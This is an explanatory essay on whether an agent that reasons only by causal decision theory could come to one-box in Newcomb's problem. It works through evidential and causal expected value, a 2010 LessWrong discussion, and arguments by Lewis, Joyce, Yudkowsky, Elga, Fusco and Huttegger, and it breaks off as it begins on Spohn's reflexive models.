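# Can an ordinary causal reasoner discover one-boxing in Newcomb's problem?

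## What is Newcomb's problem, and what would count as discovering one-boxing?

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent with given beliefs and aims ought to choose. A player faces an open box that holds $1,000 and a closed box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take only the closed box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Earlier, a predictor with an excellent record studied the player and forecast the choice. The predictor put the million in the closed box if it expected one-boxing and left the box empty if it expected two-boxing. Many authors call the predictor Omega and imagine a superhuman intelligence, though the problem does not depend on that.

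The order of events matters. The predictor makes the forecast, fills the closed box or leaves it empty, and takes no further part. Only then does the player, who knows all these rules, choose. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published the first discussion of it in 1969. There are four possible results:

| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
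|---|---|---|
| Player takes the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Player takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Philosophers still disagree about the right choice. One-boxers point out that people who take one box nearly always leave rich. Two-boxers answer that the contents are already settled, and that both boxes together always hold $1,000 more than the closed box alone. An agent that reasons only about causes and effects seems bound to take both boxes. We need some definitions before asking whether it could discover one-boxing on its own, without anyone adding something special to its reasoning.

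### Two ways of rating an act

Both camps calculate expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the products. A lottery ticket with a one-in-ten chance of winning $50 has an expected value of $5. The two camps disagree about which probabilities to use.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) rates an act by how good the world is likely to be, given that the agent performs it. The EDT score of an act *a* is the sum, over all outcomes *o*, of P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*), where U(*o*) is the outcome's value to the agent and P(*o* | *a*) is the probability someone would assign to the outcome on learning that the agent does *a*. Causal decision theory (CDT) rates an act by what it would bring about, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. The CDT score is the sum of P(*o* | do(*a*)) × U(*o*), where "do" means that the agent imagines making *a* happen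 rather than learning that it has happened.

In most decisions the two sums agree. In Newcomb's problem they come apart. Write r for the predictor's accuracy, the probability that the forecast matches the choice, whichever choice the player makes. On the evidential reckoning a one-boxer gets the million with probability r and nothing otherwise, which comes to 1,000,000r. A two-boxer gets $1,000 when the predictor is right and $1,001,000 when the predictor is wrong:

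1,000r + 1,001,000(1 − r) = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000r

One-boxing comes out ahead as soon as 2,000,000r exceeds 1,001,000, that is, once r exceeds 0.5005.

| Accuracy r | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.5005 | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 0.6 | $600,000 | $401,000 |
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

The threshold is so close to 50% because the prize in the closed box is so much larger than the prize in the open one. With a prize of s in the open box and L in the closed one, the same algebra gives a threshold of 1/2 + s/(2L). If L were $2,000 instead of $1 million, EDT would favour one-boxing only when the predictor is right more than 75% of the time.

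CDT has no threshold and recommends two-boxing at every value of r. The choice does not cause the forecast, so CDT uses the same probability that the million is in the box for both options, which makes the expected payoff of two-boxing $1,000 higher.

### Why causal reasoning is the default

Ignoring evidence about a million dollars may look perverse. The case for doing so comes from problems of another kind. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, asks the reader to imagine a gene that causes both a taste for chewing gum and fatal throat abscesses. Gum itself gives some protection against the abscesses. The death rates run as follows:

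| | Chews gum | Does not chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Gene present | 89% | 99% |
| Gene absent | 8% | 11% |

(Philosophers had long told a similar story about smoking and a hidden lesion. Gum has the advantage that readers do not already know it to be deadly.)

In both rows chewers die less often, by ten percentage points among carriers of the gene and by three among everyone else. But pooling the rows can reverse the comparison. If nine in ten chewers carry the gene and only one in ten abstainers do, about 81% of chewers die of abscesses, against about 20% of abstainers. Someone who applied EDT to those pooled figures, knowing nothing else, would choose not to chew gum and so raise her risk of dying.

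CDT avoids the mistake. Chewing gum doesn't change whether the agent has the gene, so she uses the same probability g of carrying it in both calculations. Her risk is 0.89g + 0.08(1 − g) if she chews and 0.99g + 0.11(1 − g) if she does not, and the second figure is larger for every g. Defenders of EDT reply that an agent who feels the craving for gum already has most of the evidence that she carries the gene, so she learns little more about her genes by giving in. This may well rescue EDT in this case, but only by reaching the answer that causal reasoning gave directly. The same causal reasoning keeps people from avoiding doctors' waiting rooms just because the people in them tend to be ill.

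Causal graphs, which are diagrams whose arrows run from causes to their direct effects, make the habit precise. In a garden with a sprinkler on a timer, the season affects whether it rains and whether the sprinkler runs. Rain and the sprinkler each wet the pavement, and a wet pavement is slippery. Suppose the dry season lasts half the year, and the sprinkler runs on 80% of dry-season days and 10% of other days. A neighbour who sees it running can infer with about 89% probability that it is the dry season. If the neighbour switches it on instead, the pavement still gets wet, but the running sprinkler is no evidence about the season, so the probability stays at 50%.

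Switching the sprinkler on by hand is an intervention because it sets a variable from outside. This cuts the arrows into the variable and leaves the variable's causes unchanged. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, a post on LessWrong, a community website about reasoning and artificial intelligence, lists this surgery on graphs as one of the prerequisites for learning the newer decision theories. A causal reasoner treats its own acts as interventions too. In the gum case, it cuts the arrow from the gene to the chewing, keeps the arrow from the chewing to the abscesses, and reads the result off the altered graph.

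An *ordinary causal reasoner* is an agent that models the world by causes and effects and chooses using only CDT. Such an agent does very well with sprinklers, gum and nearly everything else that people decide in a day.

### The question of September 2010

A LessWrong commenter asked whether such an agent could arrive at one-boxing unaided in *Open Thread September, Part 3*, the site's general discussion page for late September 2010. Another participant posted on the same page that Yudkowsky's manuscript on timeless decision theory (TDT) had just become public. TDT treats a choice as the output of an abstract computation, which the predictor's forecast also reflects. An agent that follows TDT takes one box and chews the gum.

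The commenter was suspicious of the enthusiasm. People on the site hoped that theories of this kind would also justify voting, cooperation between strangers and even trade between possible worlds, but the commenter took only Newcomb's problem seriously. Much of the complaint was about method, because the thought experiments relied on powers of prediction that nobody has. The commenter thought it would be better to start with a predictor no better than chance, where CDT is supposed to work and two-boxing is plainly right, then raise the accuracy until something goes wrong and look at what had changed. Physicists do the same when they start an experiment at low energies and increase them.

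A participant objected to the analogy because game theory is mathematics, so anyone can test the extreme case directly. That is true, but the gradual approach is still informative. The commenter guessed that a slightly accurate predictor would call for a mixed strategy, one-boxing with some probability p and two-boxing otherwise, and that CDT might not really hold p at zero. Another participant replied with the calculation above. If r is the same whatever the player does, the value of a mixture lies on a straight line between the values of the two pure choices, so one of the pure choices is always best, except when r is exactly 0.5005 and all options tie. The participant also calculated that, to reach this threshold, the predictor needs 721 nanobits of information about how the player decides, which is less than a millionth of the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question. According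 to the same participant, an agent that follows CDT keeps two-boxing however high r is.

A third participant noticed that these calculations make the strong assumption that the predictor's errors have nothing to do with how the player thinks. Let q₁ be the predictor's accuracy on people who one-box and q₂ its accuracy on people who two-box. One-boxing then has an evidential value of 1,000,000q₁, and two-boxing has 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − q₂), so one-boxing has the higher value only if q₁ + q₂ exceeds 1.001. Suppose a predictor forecasts one-boxing for everybody, in a population where 60% of people do one-box. It is right 60% of the time, but q₁ is 1 and q₂ is 0. The million is always there, so even EDT favours taking both boxes.

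People on LessWrong returned to this in a later thread, *is causal decision theory plus self modification enough*. One commenter argued that a player should two-box against a predictor who relies on psychological tests taken in childhood. Someone answered that if players regularly won with that argument, the predictor could not have the 90% success rate assumed in the example. The reply was that the rate could easily hold if only one player in ten used the argument. Both points are right as far as they go. A track record alone doesn't show whether the predictor is reliable for a player who reasons in some unusual way, and Newcomb's problem is difficult only if the predictor is reliable for that player too. Defining r as the same for either choice partly ensures this, but we also have to stipulate that clever reasoning doesn't make the predictor less accurate.

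The same point applies to the gum case. One participant in the 2010 thread, trying to explain why a person should chew gum and yet take one box, argued that a person can escape the gene by thinking carefully, but not the predictor. The gene causes abscesses by a biological route that doesn't depend on anyone's reasoning, while the predictor forecasts the reasoning itself. The participant then imagined a gene whose carriers are the only people who can ever be persuaded to chew, even after the research becomes famous, and every decision theorist who publishes a paper in favour of gum turns out to be a carrier. In that world, the participant thought, abstaining starts to look sensible. A causal reasoner would disagree, since gum still protects carriers and non-carriers alike, but the example shows that one-boxers are persuaded by a correlation that remains even after the agent deliberates.

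Another participant offered a quicker test. You would be glad if a stranger forced you to chew gum, but furious if a stranger forced you to take both boxes, because you would lose the million. This test is less convincing, because you would lose the million only if the predictor had foreseen the stranger. If the predictor had looked only at you, found a one-boxer and filled the box, the stranger's interference would leave you with $1,001,000. Unforeseen force of this kind is an intervention in the technical sense, and under an intervention both cases turn out as CDT implies.

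The low threshold impressed the commenter who had started the discussion. If an accuracy of 0.5005 was enough, a human might serve as the predictor, and someone could run the experiment. But even if one-boxers did well, the result would be hard to interpret. The predictor and the player might have coordinated because both had read about TDT and shared its concepts, even if the theory was wrong. The commenter therefore asked two questions about computer programs instead.

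The first question was whether an AI that could understand it was in a Newcomb situation could also work out what to do. Its makers might have to put in a "TDT special sauce" from the beginning, or ordinary causal reasoning might be enough if the AI could also represent the defining elements of the problem. The second question was how the predictor comes to know the player's dispositions, and whether the method matters. The commenter suggested that the easiest method would be to run a copy of the player. A related question was how the player could know that the predictor can do this.

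Someone answered the first question by pointing to a distinction in Yudkowsky's manuscript between action-determined problems, in which only the act affects the payoff, and decision-determined problems, in which the payoff depends on what kind of agent makes the decision. Ordinary causal reasoning wins on the first kind and loses on the second. This describes how a causal reasoner fares if it keeps to its rule, but it doesn't settle what the commenter wanted to know, which was whether the reasoner could notice for itself that it loses and do something about it.

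### What "discover" could mean

A convinced two-boxer would object to the word "discover", because they think one-boxing is a mistake. But we can use the word without assuming that one-boxing is right. An agent discovers one-boxing in this sense if it comes to take one box through its own reasoning or experience, without its designer having built in the answer. At least three different achievements could fit this description.

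The most demanding kind of discovery is working out one-boxing at the moment of choice. In the self-modification thread, a commenter imagined a CDT agent that has never thought about such problems and is out for a walk when Omega appears and explains the rules. To one-box, that agent would have to find a reason to leave $1,000 behind even though the predictor has already filled the boxes.

Or the agent might adopt one-boxing before the prediction. If it expects to meet a predictor that has not yet examined it, it can change its own disposition (the state that settles how it will choose), and this change may cause the predictor to fill the box in the ordinary way. The philosopher Eric Barnes, whom a participant in the thread quoted, concluded in 1997 that taking both boxes is the rational act, but that rational agents will usually take one because they have rationally acquired the disposition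 to do so. Such an agent has discovered one-boxing in this second sense, but would deny that it can be discovered in the first sense.

The remaining possibility is that the agent learns one-boxing from repeated play. An agent that meets the predictor a thousand times may find that one-boxing has paid better and do more of it. It need not represent the predictor, the forecast or the boxes as such. This probably would not have satisfied the 2010 commenter, who wanted both programs to be agents that reason from evidence, so that nobody could attribute a success to some superficial feature of the set-up.

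For all of these, the agent must also do well both against predictors and in ordinary problems without them. A participant in the self-modification thread remarked that this is the hard part, since writing a program that one-boxes is easy. A machine that always leaves the open box has discovered nothing, and it loses $1,000 whenever the boxes were filled without predicting its choice. The agent should take both boxes when the predictor is guessing and only the closed box when the predictor is good. The 2010 commenter had asked for this gradual test.

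### What a "special component" could be

The term "special sauce" is also ambiguous. A special component is anything that someone adds to reach one-boxing and that the agent would not need for everyday causal decisions. It might be a new rule for rating acts, as when a designer replaces CDT with EDT. Or someone might keep the rule and add something to the model it uses, such as an extra variable or an arrow that nobody would otherwise have drawn.

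People who know the theories well disagree about whether TDT supplies a better model or a new decision rule. In the self-modification thread, one participant thought that TDT differs from CDT only in getting a more nearly correct causal graph, which would make the addition a matter of modelling. Another thought the innovation was that the agent chooses which output the abstract procedure behind all its physical copies should give, instead of which act to perform, which is closer to a new rule. Yudkowsky's own summary has elements of both, since TDT extends causal networks to represent correlated computations and also represents the decision-maker as one of those computations.

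Wolpert and Benford (2010) argue in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* that the whole dispute is about how to model the problem. The two conflicting recommendations, they say, assume different Bayes nets (diagrams of which quantities depend on which) to connect the player's choice with the prediction. If they are right, people who disagree about whether to take one box or both may be using the same decision rule to solve different problems.

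The line between everyday causal reasoning and a new theory also needs some care. The 2010 commenter suggested that keeping a commitment, or cooperating with an exact copy of oneself, might come from thinking a little further about the situation and not from a new theory. A participant in the same thread pointed out that people constantly guess at one another's character and act on the guess. Lenders do this, and so do people who hire babysitters. A causal reasoner that deals with people must therefore already be able to represent a disposition that causes both its own later choice and someone else's forecast of that choice. A graph with this structure is ordinary. An arrow from the choice back to the forecast would go beyond the ordinary, as would a variable standing for an abstract computation, because an agent can deal with lenders and babysitters without either.

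## Why does ordinary causal reasoning take both boxes?

An ordinary causal reasoner standing in front of the boxes is unsure about only one thing that matters, which is whether the million is there. Let q be the probability it gives to a full closed box. Taking that box alone is worth 1,000,000q. Taking both brings $1,001,000 if the closed box is full and $1,000 if it is empty, which comes to

1,001,000q + 1,000(1 − q) = 1,000,000q + 1,000

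Two boxes are worth $1,000 more, whatever q is. The predictor's accuracy r affects only how much money the reasoner expects to find. Suppose it trusts the predictor and thinks it will one-box with probability p. The box is full if the predictor correctly foresaw one-boxing or wrongly foresaw it, so q = rp + (1 − r)(1 − p). With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the figures are:

| Probability p that it will one-box | Probability q that the box is full | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing |
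|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0 | 0.01 | $10,000 | $11,000 |

As a reasoner leans further towards two-boxing, it becomes more pessimistic about getting the million. But as the philosopher Melissa Fusco (2023) points out in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, two-boxing always looks better than one-boxing by the same $1,000. Once the reasoner has decided to take both boxes, it expects only $11,000, but it would expect $10,000 from taking one.

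The gradual test that the LessWrong commenter proposed in 2010 therefore reveals no error in this calculation. The reasoner's estimate of q would change if the predictor were better or if the reasoner understood its own inclinations better, but its choice doesn't depend on q.

The argument also works without numbers. If you prefer one act to another whether or not some proposition is true, and you cannot affect whether it is true, then you should perform that act. Decision theorists call this dominance reasoning. Yudkowsky suggests imagining that the closed box has no back, so that a friend can see inside but cannot signal to you. Whether she sees a million dollars or nothing, she will want you to take both boxes, so you know what she would advise before she looks.

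The case for taking both boxes depends on the choice not affecting the contents. If the predictor filled the closed box after watching the choice, the table of payoffs would look the same, but everyone would take one box. The philosopher Nick Bostrom devised a more elaborate variant in which the predictor waits like this about half the time. If s is the probability that the predictor has not yet acted, then by causal reasoning one-boxing gains 1,000,000s − 1,000 over two-boxing, so a causal reasoner takes one box when s exceeds 0.001. In the standard problem s is zero, so it takes both.

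### The causalist case that nothing remains to be discovered

The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper gave an early formal statement of this way of choosing in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978). They hold that a person weighing a major decision should ask what would happen if he performed each act. The answers are conditionals such as "if I took both boxes, I would get $1,000 more".

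One-boxers can plausibly say, "If I took one box, the predictor would have foreseen it, and the box would be full." Philosophers call this a backtracking conditional because it reasons from an act back to the earlier state that would explain it. The same reasoning would give "If I left the gum alone, I would not have had the gene", which is a poor reason to leave the gum alone. In *Why Aincha Rich*, David Lewis (1981), speaking for two-boxers in general, says that only ordinary, non-backtracking conditionals persuade them.

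"Why Ain'cha Rich?" by Lewis responds to the one-boxers' taunt that if two-boxers are so clever, they should be rich. Lewis answers that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million. There was no million to be had when they chose, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". On this view, paying people for being disposed to leave $1,000 behind doesn't make leaving it rational, just as paying people to believe that the sky is green doesn't make the belief true.

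James Joyce developed the reply in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), which Yudkowsky quotes at length. In Joyce's version, a million dollars goes into a player's bank account if a psychologist predicts that she will refuse an offer of $1,000. Rachel takes the $1,000, while Irene refuses it and has the million. When Irene asks whether she wishes she were the type who refuses, Rachel says yes, because she would have been better off. But she denies that this makes refusing sensible. She says the psychologist knew, as she does, that she is the type who takes the money, so $1,000 was the most she could get. Her wish to be like Irene is a wish for Irene's options, and with those options she would still have taken the extra $1,000.

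Gibbard and Harper argue against the taunt with a variant in which the player sees what is in the closed box before deciding whether to take the thousand. Of the million people who have played, 10,000 found a million dollars, and only 100 of those also took the thousand. The others explained that if they were the sort of person who would take it, they wouldn't be millionaires. A player who can already see the million learns nothing more about it from her choice, so on both EDT and CDT she should take the thousand. Yet the people who leave it are still the ones who get rich, so the taunt applies here too. Gibbard and Harper think leaving the thousand is absurd, and conclude that something must be wrong with the taunt.

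Yudkowsky accepts that one should leave the thousand even when the contents of the box are known, a conclusion others find absurd. He argues that someone who could choose her disposition before the prediction would choose to leave the thousand, and that we could never change theories if we rejected every theory whose advice looks foolish by the standards of our present one. The second argument is a fair point about method. But a one-boxer of his kind has to accept a lot, because knowing the contents removes the uncertainty that made one-boxing feel natural.

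Some causalists have tried to save the link between rationality and money. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* (2021) has a one-boxer, Erica, and a two-boxer, Chloe, discuss the taunt. Chloe concludes that the sign of rationality is the wealth people create over the long run, which may differ from the wealth they have. If creating wealth means making the total larger than it would otherwise have been, the two-boxer creates $1,000 more than the one-boxer in every round, while the predictor is responsible for the millions. A one-boxer will probably reply that this measure already assumes the causalist way of counting. Bales's *Richness and rationality* (2018) also defends the view that the taunt fails to settle whether CDT is adequate. That seems right, because both sides agree about who gets the money and why, but disagree about whether the poor results of people disposed to perform an act count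 against the act.

If the causalists are right, an AI that reasons well about causes and takes both boxes has overlooked nothing. To persuade it that it has, someone would have to find a fault in two-boxing that it could recognise itself.

### Is it fair to pay people for their dispositions?

Yudkowsky looks for the fault in the kind of problem CDT suits. We can make his distinction between action-determined and decision-determined problems exact by treating a decision problem as a procedure that computes what each player receives. In an action-determined problem, the procedure may use only acts the player has already performed. In a decision-determined problem, it may also use what the player is disposed to choose at some point in the problem, including choices she has not yet made. It may use nothing else about her, such as her genes, her name or the way she reasons. Newcomb's problem is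 decision-determined. In Yudkowsky's timetable, the procedure uses the player's disposition first at seven in the morning, when the predictor fills the box, and again at eight, when she picks up one box or two.

He adds the last restriction to answer the idea that Irene merely has better options, as she might have better genes. In his example, genes do matter. Everyone who chose vaccine A was ill for a week, and everyone who chose vaccine B was ill for a month, so A appears better. But everyone who tried B happened to have the same genotype, and people with the other genotype would have been ill for only a day after B. People with that other genotype who know this are foolish to choose A. To predict how long someone will be ill, we need to know her genotype as well as her choice. In Newcomb's problem we need to know only the choice, so any player disposed to take one box will find the million,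 unless the predictor makes an error.

Yudkowsky then describes an agent called Gloria, who handles decision-determined problems directly. Gloria lists the possible dispositions, works out the expected payoff of each, and acts on the best. Against a predictor with 90% accuracy, someone disposed to one-box can expect $900,000 and someone disposed to two-box $101,000, so Gloria takes one box. She can do this without believing that her choice changes what is already in the box. No agent does better than Gloria on decision-determined problems when she has full knowledge of them, and she makes the same choices as a causal reasoner on action-determined problems.

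Causalists can object that Gloria wins at a rigged game. We make decisions to bring things about, and a predictor who pays people according to how they will decide rewards a side effect of deciding, just as the eccentric rewarded a side effect of believing. Yudkowsky's best reply is a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man's car breaks down in the desert at night, and a driver stops. The man offers to pay her when they reach his home, but he cannot lie convincingly and he never does what would be worse for him. So he knows he will not pay once he is safe, the driver can see this in his face, and she leaves him there.

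Yudkowsky supposes that the rescue costs the driver $20 and the reward is $100. She wants to make $80, and has no interest in rewarding irrationality or in the man's character for its own sake. Lenders and people who hire babysitters also have to guess how someone will behave, so problems that depend on dispositions are part of normal life. The dependence can be weak, as when a driver who notices the faintest blush is slightly better than chance at telling who will pay. Yudkowsky argues that even a dependence of 0.0001 makes CDT's valuations slightly wrong. In Newcomb's problem such a small dependence would not change the decision, because an accuracy of 0.5001 is below the 0.5005 threshold for one-boxing. It could matter where the agent must choose an amount, such as how much money to put into each of several plans.

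A causal reasoner has a reason to take one box if the predictor relies on how the player behaved in earlier rounds. Taking one box now then causes the next box to be full, which is worth giving up $1,000. But this reason disappears when the predictor can follow the player's reasoning. Suppose both know that there will be five rounds. On the fifth, the causal reasoner will take both boxes because there are no later rounds to influence, and the predictor foresees this. One-boxing on the fourth round therefore cannot fill the fifth box, and the same argument applies to each earlier round. The player also has no reputation to build if the predictor is right 90% of the time whatever the player did before.

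The desert case makes it hard to dismiss Newcomb's problem as an artificial trick, but it doesn't quite show that the causal reasoner has made a mistake. A causalist can agree that an honest face is valuable and worth acquiring beforehand, while insisting that the man who has reached home gains nothing by paying. Yudkowsky claims only that a causal reasoner facing such a problem will wish it had Gloria's disposition, not that he has proved CDT irrational. Joyce's Rachel had already admitted to such a wish. To act on it and leave the $1,000, the reasoner would have to start judging its acts by the disposition they express, as Gloria does. Working on the value of q would not lead it to that criterion.

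### A problem that causal reasoners can find for themselves

Adam Elga, a causal decision theorist, gives an argument that is more awkward for his own side. His *Confession of a causal decision theorist* (2021) turns two cases adapted from the philosopher Arif Ahmed into a short proof about what he calls suppositional decision theories. In these theories, the value of an act is an average of the values of its possible outcomes, weighted by the probabilities the agent has on the supposition that it performs the act. Elga requires only that these probabilities be coherent and make the act certain. EDT and the usual versions of CDT both meet this requirement, as would many theories that nobody has yet thought of.

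In the first case, you bet on the laws of nature. Let D be the proposition that some particular deterministic theory, perhaps Newtonian mechanics, gives the true laws. Your evidence favours D, and we can suppose you are 90% sure of it. You endorse D by raising your hand and deny it by keeping your hand down. You care only about being right, so the sensible thing is to raise your hand. Elga calls this premise Bet.

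The second case has the same two acts and the same beliefs, but different prizes. Let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900, together with D, implies that you now raise your hand. You receive $1,000,000 if H is true, and an extra $1,000 if you keep your hand down. You can't change what happened in 1900, and whether or not H is true, you do better by keeping your hand down, just as you do better by taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Elga's second premise, Two-box, is that you should keep your hand down, whatever the size of the two prizes. The third, Suppositional, is that some suppositional theory gets both cases right.

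These premises contradict one another. The proof needs only a few steps:

1. Suppose that you raise your hand. If D is true, H must be true as well, since under deterministic laws only a past that leads to a raised hand could have come before one. So H is at least as probable as D on this supposition.
2. Now suppose that you keep your hand down. H and D can't both be true, because together they imply a raised hand. So H is at most as probable as the falsity of D.
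3. Bet is correct only if D, on the supposition that you raise your hand, is more probable than the falsity of D on the supposition that you don't.
4. It follows that H is more probable if you suppose your hand up than if you suppose it down. With a large enough prize for H, you should raise your hand in the second case, and Two-box is false.

If you keep your probability for D at 90% whichever act you suppose, raising your hand in the second case is worth at least $900,000 and keeping it down at most $101,000, so you behave like a one-boxer. Holding your probability for H constant instead avoids this, but then, in the first case, betting on a theory you are 90% sure of never looks better than betting against it. CDT tells an agent to hold fixed whatever its act does not cause, and most people would say that raising a hand changes neither the laws of nature nor what happened in 1900. But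 Elga proves that no way of supposing an act can keep both fixed when D is more likely than not.

Elga finds that every solution he considers has drawbacks. A causalist could give up Bet by saying that the laws depend on what we do, at least on theories that treat laws as mere summaries of what happens. Someone who gives up Two-box might let the distant past depend on present acts, or allow dominance reasoning in most cases but not in strange ones. Joyce and others have argued that an agent in such a case doesn't face a genuine Newcomb problem. Ralph Wedgwood's benchmark theory, which is outside the suppositional class, agrees with both verdicts, though critics have found apparent counterexamples. Elga doesn't choose between these options and admits he wishes he didn't have to.

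None of this proves that a causal reasoner should one-box against an ordinary predictor. A hybrid theory could recommend taking both boxes there and raising your hand in the case about 1900, where the prizes are very unusual. But a causal reasoner could discover, using only its own rule and a belief in deterministic laws, that the rule needs repair. It would not learn from this that the repaired rule must recommend one-boxing.

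### Fusco's reply to Elga

Fusco tries to defend the causalist by questioning the proof's assumption that Elga's agent has the same probabilities in both cases. Fusco accepts that the agent starts with the same probabilities but argues that they may have changed by the time it acts. When an agent learns the prizes, it may become more confident that it will perform one act, and this changes its beliefs about what a predictor foresaw. Fusco treats deterministic laws as a kind of predictor.

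The causal value of an act can change with how likely you think you are to perform it. The usual example is an old story in which Death has already written in his appointment book the city where you will be. You can go to Damascus or Aleppo. If you first think Death is 60% likely to be in Damascus, Aleppo looks safer. But as you walk towards Aleppo, you become more confident that the book says Aleppo, and Damascus starts to look better.

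Fusco gives a friendlier example, set in New Jersey. A very good predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she foresaw that you would stay there, or $15 in Secaucus if she foresaw that you would take the free bus. You have lived in Hoboken for years and are 75% confident that you'll stay. Staying has an expected value of $7.50 and leaving $3.75, so you stay, and you grow more confident that the $10 is there. Now suppose instead that a predictor has put $20 in your bank account if she foresaw that you would stay, and that $5 is waiting in Secaucus whatever she foresaw. This is a Newcomb problem with small stakes. You take the bus, and as you ride you grow more confident that the $20 isn't in your account. You started both problems equally confident that you would stay, but that confidence rose in the first and fell in the second.

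According to Fusco, Elga has shown that no single set of probabilities can support both of the choices causalists want, but his case against them requires showing that no agent who starts from a single set can end up making both. If the agent faces both problems at once, the prizes add up, and the combined problem need not be a Newcomb problem. In New Jersey, staying would pay $30 if the predictors expected the agent to stay and nothing if they expected the agent to go, while leaving on the bus would pay $25 or $20. Neither act pays more under both predictions, so a causalist need not prefer the bus.

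The New Jersey cases are good illustrations, but they may be easier than Elga's because nothing in them forces a trade-off between the past and the laws. Elga's result that an agent cannot hold both fixed applies whenever D is more likely than not, so it applies to the agent's probabilities at the end of deliberation as well as at the start. Fusco replies that we can say what the agent should do without first deciding which of the two would be different. That may be right, but a program that computes the value of each act needs a rule for supposing that act, and the rule will have to let either the past or the laws vary.

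### What introspection does to an evidential reasoner

According to the oldest argument about introspection in Newcomb's problem, an *evidential* reasoner who knows itself well enough will take both boxes. This goes against the idea that a causal reasoner who isn't led to one-boxing by studying the laws of nature might get there by studying itself, the way the predictor studied it.

Suppose that your left little finger tickles exactly when the million is in the closed box. Once you have noticed whether it tickles, your choice is no further evidence about the box, so taking both is rational even under EDT. Real players have no such tickle, but the philosophers Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey suggested in the early 1980s that knowing your own beliefs and desires can have the same effect. Whatever the predictor detected in you presumably affects your choice through those beliefs and desires.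 If you know them at the end of deliberation, your act gives you no further evidence about the prediction. This knowledge is called a metatickle.

Brian Skyrms tested the idea with a model of deliberation as a gradual process. The agent has a probability of taking both boxes, which rises while two-boxing has the higher evidential value and falls while it has the lower. Skyrms also assumed that the evidential link between act and box weakens as the agent becomes certain what it will do. An agent that starts out undecided leans towards one box. As it grows more certain, the link weakens until the two acts have equal value, and the agent stops there, nearly certain of one-boxing. An agent that starts out almost sure of two-boxing ends up completely sure. So self-knowledge did not reliably produce the answer that Eells and Jeffrey expected.

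Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, thinks that Skyrms' agent stops deliberating too early. When the two acts have equal value, the choice is still evidence about the box, so the agent can learn more by reflecting further. Huttegger keeps Skyrms' rule for how the agent's inclination moves, but changes the assumption about evidence so that the agent's probabilities of a full box given one-boxing and given two-boxing move towards each other as it deliberates, and stay equal once they meet.

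With the usual prizes, the evidential advantage of one-boxing is $1,000,000 times the difference between these two probabilities, minus $1,000. The agent might go through the following stages:

| Full box, given one-boxing | Full box, given two-boxing | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | $600,000 | $401,000 |
| 0.5004 | 0.4996 | $500,400 | $500,600 |
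| 0.5 | 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |

At first the agent moves towards taking one box. When the difference falls below 0.001, it reverses and moves towards taking two. Huttegger shows that, under his assumptions, deliberation ends in two-boxing from almost any starting point. The even odds in the last row come from a simplification that makes the two probabilities add up to 1. In a fuller version, the agent can end up certain that it will take both boxes and that the closed one is empty. A good predictor will have foreseen this, so the agent gets $1,000.

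The table also shows that, with these prizes, introspection has to remove nearly all of the initial 0.8 difference between the two probabilities before the agent's choice changes. Lewis's objection to the original argument was that decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational and don't know their own minds so well. Huttegger answers that he is comparing the best versions of the two theories, and that whether a given agent can live up to them is a separate issue. He accepts a more serious limit. If the agent believes that the predictor knows things about how it decides that it can't discover by reflection, the two probabilities may stay apart and the agent may take one box. Huttegger says such an agent doesn't act with "integrity", because it thinks that something besides its beliefs, desires and decision rule affects what it does.

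A causal reasoner takes both boxes whether or not introspection uncovers everything the predictor saw. If the predictor saw something deeper, the reasoner may have good evidence that a hidden part of itself helped determine both its choice and the contents of the box, but by its own rule it still takes both.

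## Would a better causal graph lead to one-boxing?

A causal graph can include whatever the predictor saw in the reasoner. Once it does, the reasoner may not need a new decision rule. Perhaps CDT is sound, and people have been applying it to the wrong graph.

The usual graph for Newcomb's problem has an arrow from the forecast to the contents of the closed box, and arrows from the contents and the choice to the payout. No arrow joins the choice to the forecast. Setting the choice on this graph doesn't change the contents, so taking both boxes pays $1,000 more.

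A fuller graph adds the player's disposition, with one arrow to the forecast and another to the choice. If the agent sets the disposition instead of the choice, and r is 0.99, a disposition to one-box has an expected payoff of $990,000 and a disposition to two-box $11,000. EDT gives the same figures for the two acts. No arrow runs backwards in time, and the agent has calculated only the effects of its disposition.

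It isn't the extra variable that changes the answer, though. On the fuller graph an agent can still set only the choice, which cuts the arrow from the disposition and leaves the forecast alone. The possible combinations are:

| | Takes the closed box | Takes both |
|---|---|---|
| Disposed to one-box | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| Disposed to two-box | $10,000 | $11,000 |

An agent that sets the choice compares the two figures within a row, without needing to know which row it is in. An agent that sets the disposition compares $990,000 with $11,000. An agent would do best by being disposed to take one box and then taking both, but it can't do that if its disposition settles its choice.

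Wolpert and Benford traced the dispute to a choice between Bayes nets. The statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, objects that one of their two readings makes the forecast statistically independent of the choice, which leaves the predictor with no skill. A causalist doesn't have to assume that independence, because the forecast can depend on the choice statistically but not causally. In the fuller graph, this happens because the two have a common cause. Both camps can accept that graph and still disagree about where on it the agent acts.

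### Spohn's reflexive models

In *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn argues in detail for acting further up the graph. He had been a convinced two-boxer since 1976, but came to think it was self-pitying to complain that the predictor rewards irrationality. He still counts himself a causal decision theorist.

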